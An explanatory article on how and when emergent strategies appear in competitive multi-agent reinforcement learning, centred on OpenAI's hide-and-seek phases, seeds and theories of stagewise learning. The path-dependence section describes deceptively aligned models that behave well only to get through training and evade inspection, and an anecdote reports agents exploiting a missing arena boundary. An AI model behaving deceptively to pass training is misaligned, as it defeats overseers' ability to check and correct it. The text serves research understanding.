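# The order and timing of emergent strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

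## Competing agents, self-made curricula and strategy phases

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When agents compete, one agent's progress changes the problem for the others. If defenders learn to build a barricade, the attackers have a reason to learn to climb it with ladders. Once they do, the defenders have a reason to hide the ladders. Researchers call such strategies emergent because nobody programs them in or rewards the agents for them directly.

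This kind of training can pass through phases (some papers say "stages"), periods when one strategy dominates play until another displaces it. The best-documented case is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI counted six phases (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). This raises the question of whether agents retrained from scratch would develop the same strategies, in the same order, after the same amount of training, or whether these depend on chance.

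### Learning from reward

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the systems covered here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's numerical parameters. An episode is one game from start to finish, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout" in OpenAI's teaching page *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*.

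The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the total reward over an episode. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to win sooner.

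Policy-gradient methods improve the policy in a loop. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better that action turned out than the policy's average choice in the same situation. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

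The hide-and-seek agents learned by a widely used version of this, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves at once. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that the algorithm compares an action's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a good action, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, changing the probability further doesn't improve the training objective. ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 10% to 12% in one round of updating improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't. The policy can still overshoot this limit. If the probability grows by 20% each round, a good action that starts at 0.1% takes about 35 rounds to pass 50%.

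PPO can learn only from behaviour that the agent has tried. It explores by sampling actions from its current policy, and it can't estimate the advantage of an action that never appears in a batch. Suppose a useful trick takes five particular actions in a row, and an untrained agent picks each of them one time in ten. The agent will complete the trick about once in 100,000 attempts, and completing only four of the five steps may earn no reward. Policies also become less random during training, because updates favour actions that already bring reward. The agent can therefore settle in a local optimum, a strategy that does better than any small variation on it but much worse than some very different strategy.

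### Self-play

An agent learning a competitive game needs opponents, and self-play provides them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The agent therefore faces opponents near its own skill level as it improves, which is why Baker and colleagues describe self-play as a natural curriculum. Some laboratories extend this with population-based training, in which they train many agents at once and replace weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.

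Because the opponents are also learning, the environment is non-stationary from each agent's point of view. A move that won most games a million episodes ago may lose most games now, even though the rules and the way the agent plays the move are the same. This makes the algorithm's estimates of which actions work go out of date, but it also makes phases possible. In game theory, the best response to an opponent is the strategy that gets the most reward against that opponent. When the opponent changes, the best response can change too, and a strategy that was useless may begin to work. A strategy that works because the opponent uses some particular other strategy is a counter-strategy.

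### The autocurriculum and the arms race

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a paper from DeepMind, introduced the term "autocurriculum" for the resulting series of problems. It begins with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player answers each black stone with a white one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia. The board and the stones are the same, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from the opponent.

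In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that researchers choose to make learning easier. In an autocurriculum, agents create a sequence of new learning problems for one another by changing their own behaviour. Leibo and colleagues call each new problem a challenge, meaning a change in how good one policy is relative to others. In their simplest example, one player's two options give the same reward as long as the other player sticks to strategy A. When the other player switches to B, the rewards differ, and the first player can learn to choose the better option.

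This partly solves the problem of untried behaviour. An agent whose old habit stops working will drift away from it without any special incentive to try new things, because the ordinary update makes actions that now do badly less likely and other actions more likely. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. An agent still needs luck to find the new strategy. Agents must also learn to carry it out as a sequence of elementary movements, which Leibo and colleagues treat separately from learning which strategy to choose. For example, climbing may be the right response to a barricade long before any agent can position a ladder. Leibo and colleagues subtitled their paper a manifesto, and they argue from examples without an experiment of their own.

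Their model for competition is the evolutionary arms race. In *Arms races between and within species*, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs (1979) described how an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, can change the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, and lead to a counter-adaptation. If this repeats, it may become a runaway escalation. The two sides need not be equally matched. By their life-dinner principle, a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. Prey are under stronger selection than predators because prey that loses a chase loses its life, while the predator only loses a dinner when the prey escapes. Progress at one stage of the contest also doesn't carry over to the next. For example, the hosts of cuckoos are very good at detecting a cuckoo's egg but very bad at detecting its nestling.

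Arms races can also end, and Dawkins and Krebs list several possible outcomes. One lineage may drive the other to extinction, or reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum that suits them, as flowers and bees seem to have done. The race may also cycle forever.

A well-known problem in self-play is cycling, in which agents return to old strategies instead of improving. In a transitive game, if strategy A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so strategies can be ranked from worst to best. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, and agents learning it can move from rock to paper to scissors and back without making lasting progress. Cycling can also occur in a transitive game if the newest agents forget how to beat an old strategy, which can then return. According to Leibo and colleagues, the usual remedy is to train against many varied earlier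 versions as well as the latest one. Some forgetting is harmless. The chess program AlphaZero often played certain openings in the middle of its training but had dropped them by the end, presumably because it had found better ones.

### Runs and seeds

Researchers can repeat agents' training from the start to see whether strategies emerge in the same order, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of cuckoos and their hosts to see whether adaptations involving eggs would again come before those involving nestlings. A run is one complete training process from a fresh start, and chance affects it in several ways. The network's initial parameters are random, the agent draws its actions at random from the probabilities in its policy, and many environments shuffle their layout between episodes. Random number generators produce all these choices, and the seed is the number used to start the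 generators. Runs that differ only in seed have the same rules, rewards and algorithm, so any differences between them are due to chance.

Small differences can grow, because an agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed so much that, based on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016), someone would have concluded that the groups used different methods.

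Results from only a few seeds can be unreliable in newer work too. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested two reward functions with three seeds each and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. Under one reward function the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. The spread between runs was larger than the difference between the reward functions. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran every method with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The margin of error on the final score was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower margin than all 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

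These measurements cover what agents do after training, and the order in which strategies appear could well vary less between runs than the scores do. But they are a reason for caution about small samples, and Baker and colleagues plotted three seeds for their main result. If 70% of all possible runs followed a certain order, three runs would all follow it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and a researcher who saw only those three might conclude that the order always holds.

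### Content, order and timing

"The same thing happened again" can mean several things. In a hypothetical castle game, attackers try to take a flag from defenders. Researchers train three runs that differ only in seed and record the onset time of each phase, which is the amount of training, in millions of episodes, before the phase begins. Here, a phase counts as having begun once its strategy appears in a tenth of all games.

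| Strategy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers rush the flag | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Defenders close the gate | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Attackers climb a ladder | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Attackers send a decoy | 60 | 150 | 12 |

All three runs end up with all four strategies, but this result depends on how long the researchers wait. If they had stopped at 50 million episodes, run 2 would have shown neither the ladder nor the decoy, and they might have concluded that it had missed these strategies when it was only slower to develop them.

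Order is the sequence in which the phases begin, regardless of the intervals between them. It can be fixed for some phases and variable for others. Runs 1 and 2 have the same order, while in run 3 the decoy comes second instead of last. In all three, the gate closes before the ladder goes up, because climbing is slower than walking through an open gate and becomes worthwhile only after the defenders shut it. A decoy is useful whether the gate is open or shut, so it can appear early or late.

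Run 2 goes through the same phases in the same order as run 1, but reaches each one two and a half times as late. Runs 1 and 3 both enter their last phase at 60 million episodes, but through different sequences of phases. Averaging the three runs would hide most of these differences. Ladder use would appear to rise gradually between 40 and 100 million episodes, even if each run had switched to ladders almost at once. Defining the start of a phase as the point when a strategy appears in half of all games, instead of a tenth, would make onsets later and might reverse the order of two phases that begin close together.

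### Path dependence

Whether training runs repeat themselves also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) considered models that have other aims and behave well only to get through training. During training, such a model looks the same as one with the intended aims. To judge which kind training is likely to produce, Hubinger compared high and low path dependence. With high path dependence, different runs can arrive at very different models depending on what each learned along the way, whereas with low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

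Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, after further training on identical data, sometimes performed quite differently on new tests. Hubinger thinks path dependence is especially common in reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed on one run and learn almost nothing on the next. The evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a network struggles with an arithmetic task for a very long time and then learns the exact algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence for machine learning in general and treated high and low as ends of a continuum.

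A follow-up post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. For runs and seeds, a slightly narrower sense matters, which is how much chance events early in training change what the model finally learns. The post also distinguishes between predicting the final model from the midpoint of the same run and predicting it from the end of a different run. It leaves open whether success with one implies failure with the other. The difference matters in practice for safety, because an inspection halfway through training is of little use if later training replaces what the inspectors saw.

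If every seed goes through the same phases, a finished run is a good guide to the next one, but inspecting a run at its midpoint can still miss strategies that have yet to appear. A difference in order alone does not establish path dependence. Runs 1 and 3 of the castle game reach the same four strategies in different orders, and chance would have changed the outcome only if the early decoy had kept the ladder from ever appearing.

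## The six phases of OpenAI's hide-and-seek

The castle game's strategies are easy to recognise because the example lists them. Baker and colleagues had no such list when they trained agents to play hide-and-seek, so they had to work out from the agents' behaviour when one strategy had given way to another. They found six strategies and had not expected the last two.

### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated square arena. The hiders try to stay out of the seekers' line of sight, and the seekers try to keep a hider in view. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, and two movable ramps. It also has immovable walls and rooms, generated at random. The MuJoCo physics engine calculates how everything moves and collides.

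Each agent is a sphere that can move along the floor and turn, grab an object and hold on to it, and lock an object in place. It can combine these actions in a single step. To grab or lock an object, the agent has to be close to it and facing it. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so a hider that locks a box or ramp first can stop the seekers from moving it for the rest of the game.

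The agents receive numbers rather than images. These give the positions and velocities of objects and other agents, along with the sizes of the boxes, but only for things in an agent's line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. Each agent has 30 distance sensors arranged around its body, and its input also includes which team every agent belongs to and how much preparation time is left.

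An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 40%, or 96 steps, are preparation time, when the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite. For example, if all the hiders stay out of sight for 100 of the 144 steps, each hider's total is 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker's is −56. Agents receive no reward for touching a box, building a shelter or climbing a ramp, so they have a reason to do these things only if it helps them hide or seek.

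The only other reward is a penalty of −10 for an agent that strays too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that early versions of the game had no boundary. The hiders learned to pick up a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the arena and penalised agents that left it. In the early versions, the autocurriculum stalled at its first step. The seekers had no effective reply to a hider who could retreat without limit, so the hiders had no reason to try anything else.

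### Training

OpenAI trained the agents by self-play with PPO, using the same algorithms and computing infrastructure as for two earlier projects, the Dota 2 player OpenAI Five and the robot hand Dactyl. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, doubted the project's usefulness for this reason, and said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that it contained no groundbreaking methods. Standard methods are an advantage for studying the phases, though, because they make it more likely that the series of strategies came from the game and the competition rather than from some peculiarity of the algorithm.

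All hiders and seekers shared the parameters of one policy network. Each agent had its own observations and memory, so a hider did not automatically have access to what its teammate saw. The observations indicated which side an agent was on, and the network learned to behave differently in each role. Because the parameters were shared, practice in one role might help in the other. For example, a network that has learned to drag boxes as a hider may not have to learn it again as a seeker. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent separate parameters, the agents still reached all six phases but needed more games, which suggests that sharing speeds up the sequence but is not necessary for it.

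The number of boxes and agents varies from game to game, so the network must handle inputs of different lengths. It converts each object and agent into a list of numbers, then relates them to each other using attention, a method also found in language models. Their order doesn't affect the result, and the calculation excludes anything the agent can't see.

PPO estimates advantages using a second network, the value function, which predicts an agent's expected return from its current situation. In hide-and-seek, this network received the full state of the game during training, including everything hidden from the agent. Suppose a hider is sitting in a shelter while a seeker outside pushes a ramp towards it. The hider can't see the ramp, but the value function can account for it and lower the predicted return before the seeker jumps in. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the hider's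 own actions from events the hider couldn't have known about. The value function isn't used to choose actions, so the hider still has to play using only what it can see and remember.

In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Baker told Benson that about 4,000 games ran in parallel during training and that the agents finished nearly 500 million games within five days, which is more than 1,100 games a second.

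### From running away to surf defence

The agents begin by moving at random. In the first phase, running and chasing, the seekers learn to pursue the hiders and the hiders learn to flee. The hiders can use the preparation time to get a head start, but they leave the boxes and ramps alone. A seeker that catches up with a hider in the open can keep it in view, and the hiders lose a point for each step it does so. The hiders would therefore benefit from anything that blocks the seekers' view for longer than a head start does.

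After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build forts. They push several boxes together, or against existing walls, and lock them in place before the seekers can move. Hiders on the same team often fetch a box each, although they receive no reward for dividing up the work. Chasing is now of little use to the seekers, because they can't reach or see anyone inside a well-built fort.

After another 75 million episodes, at about 100 million in total, the seekers learn to move a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump over the wall. This works because the hiders' forts are open at the top.

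Ramp defence follows about 10 million episodes later. The hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they will build, and lock them there. Quanta Magazine also shows hiders bringing the ramps inside the fort. The hiders must now secure the ramps and build their fort in the same 96 preparation steps, and the seekers are again outside the walls, with no ramp they can move.

Baker and colleagues originally believed that this would be the last phase. The seekers seemed to have lost their only tool, and no new strategy took over for the next 270 million episodes. After about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began box surfing. Locking a ramp stops the seekers from moving it but not from climbing it, so they bring an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. They can ride the box because the simulator lets agents push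 themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground.

The hiders respond with surf defence, locking all the boxes in place before they build their shelter so that the seekers have nothing to ride. Baker and colleagues give no onset time for this phase, but Quanta Magazine put it at 458 million games. It is the most demanding of the hiders' strategies, since the arena can hold as many as nine boxes and the hiders have no more preparation time than before. Teams of two hiders lock 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider does, and teams of three lock 36% more. These gains are modest for two or three times as many hiders, perhaps partly because an arena with few boxes leaves little for the extra hiders to do.

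OpenAI said it had not known that its environment supported some of these strategies, and Baker told Benson that box surfing was probably the biggest surprise. According to Quanta Magazine, the first four strategies had not surprised the team, and after ramp defence they suspected that the agents had nothing more to discover. If they had stopped training at 300 million episodes, they would have seen only four of the six phases.

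The onset times are approximate, and the published figures differ. Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games, compared with 380 million in the paper. The discrepancy for ramp defence matters more. Adding up the intervals gives an onset of about 110 million episodes, but elsewhere in the same paper, Baker and colleagues report that their default model took 132.3 million. That difference of 22 million is more than twice the reported interval of 10 million episodes between ramp use and ramp defence, so the interval is only a rough estimate. The figures do indicate that the hiders took much less time to counter ramps than the seekers took to counter forts, and that surfing took far longer than either.

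*AgentGarten* (2026), which restages the game with one hider and one seeker, nevertheless compares its own agents with OpenAI's onset times of 25 million episodes for shelters and 100 million for ramps. It cautions against treating the comparison as a ratio of efficiency, because its agents learn in a fundamentally different way.

### Recognising a phase

Plotting an agent's reward shows its progress when it learns alone, but in hide-and-seek the reward depends as much on the opponents as on the agent. The hiders' reward may stay flat because both teams have stopped learning, or because both are becoming far more skilful at the same rate.

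When one team pulls ahead, the reward changes, but it goes up and down repeatedly. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) describes this pattern in a slightly modified version of the game. The hiders' reward falls as the seekers learn to chase, rises with the first barricades, falls when the seekers start using ramps, and rises again when the hiders learn to keep the ramps away from them. The same reward can therefore occur in several phases, so a researcher can't identify the phase from the reward alone.

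A new strategy may not improve its own side's reward. In the original experiment, the hiders' reward kept falling in the sixth phase, after they had discovered surf defence. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time before they can lock every box. The seekers may also still be getting better at surfing, in which case the defence could be slowing the hiders' losses without reversing them.

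Elo ratings solve part of this problem. The system comes from chess and gives each player a number. The difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other, so a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76% of the available points. Researchers can play current agents against older ones to find out whether the agents have improved, even if the reward is flat. But OpenAI points out that such ratings don't show whether the improvement comes from a new strategy or from doing the old one better. Hiders could gain 200 points by building forts more quickly or by learning to lock up the ramps, and only the second would be a new phase. A single number per player also can't represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

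Baker and colleagues measured what the agents did with the objects. For each game, they recorded the furthest any box moved, the furthest any ramp moved, and how many boxes and how many ramps were locked at the end. They took the same four measurements for the preparation time alone, giving eight statistics. Seekers can't move during preparation, so anything that happens to a box or ramp in that time is the hiders' doing.

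| Phase | Side that adapts | Reported onset (millions of episodes) | Main change in the statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | None |
| Fort building | Hiders | About 25 | Hiders move and lock more boxes during preparation |
| Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 | Ramps move more after preparation |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 | Hiders move and lock more ramps during preparation |
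| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 | Boxes move slightly more after preparation |
| Surf defence | Hiders | About 458 | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation |

The timing of a ramp's movement within a game helps distinguish attack from defence. A seeker dragging a ramp five metres to a fort adds as much to the total distance ramps move as a hider dragging one five metres to the edge of the arena. If the ramp moves during preparation, the move must be defensive. Kanitscheider and Edwards used this to detect ramp use and ramp defence in their experiments. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for training agents on thousands of processors, tracked its hide-and-seek agents' progress by counting the ramps locked during preparation.

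The evidence is less clear for box surfing. Surfing moves boxes after the preparation time, but Baker and colleagues found only a slight increase in that movement, and a seeker pushing a box along the floor would also increase it. Someone had to watch the seekers play to know that they were riding the boxes. Statistics like these are much better for dating a known strategy than for discovering an unexpected one. For example, a count of locked ramps would have shown that the hiders were still defending at 380 million episodes, but not that the defence had stopped working.

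Kanitscheider and Edwards noticed another possible marker, which they call anecdotal. When a new skill appears, the value function's estimates change rapidly in most situations, but the agents' choice of actions often changes substantially only at a few key moments, such as when an agent picks up a ramp. This makes sense if a phase begins with a small change in behaviour that has large consequences. Once seekers can climb into forts, a hider's prospects are worse from the first step of the game, even though the seekers play much of it as they did before.

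Baker and colleagues plotted each statistic for three seeds, with a dotted line for each run and a solid line for the average, and marked the six phases on the same graphs. The headline onset times are therefore a single set of figures for all three runs. They show roughly when each strategy took hold, but little about how much the runs differed.

### Testing policies from each phase

By the sixth phase, the agents have learned skills they lacked in the first, but those skills might only be useful in hide-and-seek. To find out whether the agents had become more capable in general, Baker and colleagues designed five tests in the same kind of simulated world, but without opponents. The agents could practise each test, a procedure known as fine-tuning, before the researchers compared their results.

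Three of the tests involve memory and keeping track of objects. In Object Counting, the agent stays in one spot while objects move out of view, and must predict how many went left and how many went right. In Lock and Return, it must find a box, lock it and go back to where it started. In Sequential Lock, it must lock several boxes in an order it has to discover. The other two tests involve manipulation. In one, the agent must move boxes to marked positions, and in the other it must build a shelter around an object.

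Baker and colleagues compared the performance of policies from each of the six phases. On navigation tests such as Lock and Return, performance improved through training, which they take as a sign that the agents' memory was improving. This fits the game, since hiders in the later phases have to travel around the arena securing boxes and ramps and then get back to their shelter in time.

Performance on Object Counting, by contrast, seemed transient, varying with the phase instead of improving steadily through training. If an ability can fade in this way, later phases don't simply add to earlier ones.

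Performance on the manipulation tests was largely unrelated to phase. This is surprising because moving boxes is the skill that seems to improve the most to an observer. Policies from the fort-building phase onwards could build a shelter from boxes in the game, but they were not consistently better than policies from the running-and-chasing phase at arranging boxes for other purposes.

Baker and colleagues also compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no previous training and agents that had trained alone in the same world with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. OpenAI describes the agents trained alone as moving boxes around with no apparent direction. When the researchers counted states in more detail, including everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents' interactions with objects became even less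 meaningful. The reward for novelty led agents to move boxes but not to build with them, which supports the view that competition led to the forts and the use of ramps.

The hide-and-seek agents learned faster or scored higher on several of the tests, but their advantage was small. OpenAI attributed this to entangled skills, meaning that the network had not stored the ability to place a box precisely separate from the situations in which it used that ability, so the agents could not apply it elsewhere with only a little practice. OpenAI expected agents to develop more general skills in more varied environments, where they would have to use the same ability in many contexts.

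OpenAI has published the game and four of the five tests in *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The release also includes some trained policies, so other researchers can watch them play without repeating the training.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work of this kind aims to imitate evolution, which fits an organism to one niche, or the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve new problems. The transfer results are closer to fitting a niche. The phases are numbered in the order in which strategies displaced one another in one contest. A policy from phase 6 is better adapted to opponents from phase 5 than a policy from phase 1 would be, but it may be better, worse or about the same on a task outside that contest.

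## Why one strategy comes before another

A strategy can appear late in training because it was useless earlier, because the agents lacked a skill it requires, or because they were unlikely to stumble on it. The first two causes can rule out an order entirely. The third only makes one order more likely than another, so a sequence that depends on it is less certain to repeat.

### Incentive, skill and difficulty

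A counter-strategy earns no reward until the opponent uses the strategy it counters. If a hider in the first phase of hide-and-seek happens to lock a ramp, its reward is the same as if it had left the ramp alone, because the seekers can't climb ramps yet. PPO therefore doesn't make locking more likely. Locking may even reduce the hider's reward, since it could have spent the time running away. Once the seekers can climb ramps, locking them keeps the seekers out of the fort, and PPO starts to make locking more likely.

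Some strategies also contain others. Box surfing begins with a climb up a ramp, so a seeker can't surf until it can climb, however much it would gain from surfing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) measured this kind of dependence in language models by tracking simple tasks, and composite tasks built from them, during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Composites generally emerged after their components, but 19 came before one of their components and 3 came before both. A task counted as learned at 80% success, so a model may have been able to use a component before then. A seeker may likewise need only a clumsy climb to begin surfing. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a stricter pattern, the domino effect, in which some skills start to improve right after others finish. In its simplest model, a network learns strongly hierarchical tasks one at a time.

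When two strategies both increase reward from the start and neither is part of the other, the one that is easier to find usually comes first. If the chance of finding each one stays constant, with rates a and b per million episodes, the strategy with rate a comes first with probability a/(a + b). A strategy found at ten times the rate of the other therefore comes first in ten out of eleven runs on average. Baker and colleagues call the discovery of tool use in hide-and-seek a difficult exploration problem, because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward.

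### The transitions in hide-and-seek

The classification below is an inference from the rules of the game and the agents' behaviour.

| New strategy | Would it have paid earlier? | Skill it builds on | Likely reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort building | Yes, though less against seekers that wander at random | None beyond moving about | Difficulty, some incentive |
| Ramp use | Hardly, because seekers could reach hiders on foot | None beyond moving objects | Incentive |
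| Ramp defence | No | Moving and locking objects | Incentive |
| Box surfing | Yes, once there were forts, but a ramp alone was easier | Climbing ramps | Difficulty, skill and some incentive |
| Surf defence | No | Locking boxes | Incentive |

Ramp use and box surfing are the hardest pair to classify. Both get a seeker over the wall of a fort, so either would have been useful as soon as the hiders built one. Ramp use probably came first because it is easier and because surfing itself includes a climb. Seekers also had little incentive to learn surfing while they could push a ramp up to the fort, since surfing is a more elaborate way to get the same result. It becomes worth learning only when the hiders stop the seekers from using ramps this way.

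Surfing also depends on how the hiders defend themselves. Seekers can still climb ramps that hiders lock at the edge of the arena, but not ramps that hiders take into the fort. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler "quadrant" arena, which has a single room and doesn't let agents lock ramps. The hiders pulled the ramp into the room, and the sequence ended at ramp defence. This fits the explanation, although the quadrant also has only two boxes, and the hiders need both to block the doors.

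If an early strategy never appears, agents have no reason to learn the counter-strategies that depend on it. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields. The seekers had little use for a ramp because there was no fort to climb into, and these runs had two phases instead of six.

### A worked example

Rewards from another version of the quadrant game provide a rough check on the role of incentive. Chen, Xu and colleagues trained two hiders against one seeker, with one box and one ramp, in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023). They started many games from positions that offered useful practice. Episodes lasted 80 steps instead of 240, with the same reward per step as in the original game.

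The agents went through the first four phases. The hiders' average reward was about −20 in running and chasing, 30 in fort building, 25 in ramp use and 40 in ramp defence. These figures fill four of the six cells in a table of the hiders' reward:

| Hiders' strategy | Seeker only chases | Seeker can also use the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Run away | −20 | −20 (assumed) |
| Build a fort | 30 | 25 |
| Build a fort and secure the ramp | 30 (assumed) | 40 |

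Under the assumed values, a counter-strategy earns nothing unless opponents use the strategy it counters. For example, a ramp doesn't help a seeker catch hiders in the open, and securing the ramp doesn't help hiders against a seeker that never uses it.

Play starts in the top left cell, with the hiders at −20. Their best response to a chasing seeker is to build a fort, which raises their reward to 30. Securing the ramp as well would take extra work and earn them nothing more. The seeker's best response to a fort is to use the ramp, which cuts the hiders' reward to 25. The hiders then secure the ramp and get 40. So far, best responses reproduce the order that Chen and colleagues observed. The seeker was still losing when it used the ramp, which shows that a new strategy only has to improve on the old one to spread.

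The next step fails because a seeker that holds the hiders to 40 by trying to use the ramp could hold them to 30 by going back to chasing. The hiders could then stop securing the ramp, the seeker could go back to using it, and the strategies would cycle. Changing the assumed 30 doesn't help, because the value must be 30 or less for the hiders to have no reason to secure the ramp from the start, but 40 or more for the seeker to have no reason to go back to chasing.

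The likely explanation is that the four figures come from agents at different skill levels. Chen and colleagues marked the phases by turning points in the hiders' reward during training, and both sides kept getting better at what they already did. They treat 40 as the point where the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The hiders would therefore still get at least 40 if the seeker only chased. They got 30 in the second phase, so they must have become better at hiding behind a barricade since then. If that improvement accounts for 10 points, securing the ramp was worth about 30 at the earlier skill level, whichever way the seeker played. Securing the ramp then only cancels the ramp's effect, and the sequence can stop there.

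The drop in the hiders' reward from 30 to 25 probably understates how much the ramp helped the seeker. The reward starts rising again as soon as the hiders' defence improves faster than the seeker's attack, which may happen well before the seeker has mastered the ramp.

### Which strategies can swap places

Some strategies must come before others because they provide the incentive or skill that the later ones need, but other pairs can emerge in either order. These constraints form a partial order. In hide-and-seek, forts must come before ramp use, ramp use before both ramp defence and box surfing, and box surfing before surf defence. Ramp defence could come before box surfing, between box surfing and surf defence, or after both, so the constraints allow three orders for the six phases.

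Judging by the reported intervals, surfing was unlikely to emerge before ramp defence. The average wait was roughly 10 million episodes for ramp defence and 270 million for surfing. If the agents had a constant chance per episode of finding each strategy, and surfing had been as useful early in training as it was later, surfing would come first in about one run in 28 (10/280 ≈ 0.036). The real chance is probably lower, because surfing was less useful while the seekers could still move the ramps. Both waits are approximate, so this is only a rough estimate.

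Difficulty alone can produce a fairly stable order if the differences are large enough. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tasks emerged in a similar order across models, even those trained on different data. The rank correlation between the Amber and OLMo-2 families was 0.82 to 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. But the order was consistent only when a task counted as learned once a model reached a fixed score.

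### Theories of stagewise learning

Recent theory offers a reason why simpler strategies should come first. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised learner that weighs how well a policy performs against how complex it is. A policy's regret, G, is the gap between its expected return and the best possible return. Its complexity, λ, is a number that depends on how the regret changes when the network's parameters move slightly. After n episodes, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

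F ≈ nG + λ log n

The regret term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, n, while the complexity term grows only with log n, so complexity matters more early in training and regret matters more later. A complex policy with low regret overtakes a simple policy with high regret when n/log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. If the complexities differ by 100 and the regrets by 0.05, this happens after about 20,000 episodes. If the regrets differ by only 0.025, it takes about 43,000. A strategy with a smaller advantage should therefore take longer to appear, even if it is no more complex.

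Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a grid. In some games the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The mouse first moved up or left at random. In many runs it then learned to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. Estimated complexity rose from about 28 in the first phase to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

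The researchers ran training with 14 or 15 seeds in each of twelve settings. In two settings, every run skipped the middle phase. In another, only some runs skipped it, although the runs differed only in seed. The formula allows for skipping, because a middling policy may never have the lowest F during training. The theory therefore predicts that training moves from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones, but not that every run will pass through the same phases. It is still unclear how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner.

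Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, which analyses a small language-model-style network that must carry out a chain of steps and receives a reward only if the final answer is correct. A nearly random policy gets almost no learning signal from long chains, but it can learn short ones, and this makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is smooth if each level of difficulty is only a little harder than the last, but if there is a large gap between levels, the reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The long wait before box surfing looks like the result of such a gap. However, Huang and colleagues assume that the network can already perform each single step and that every problem offers a reward from the start.

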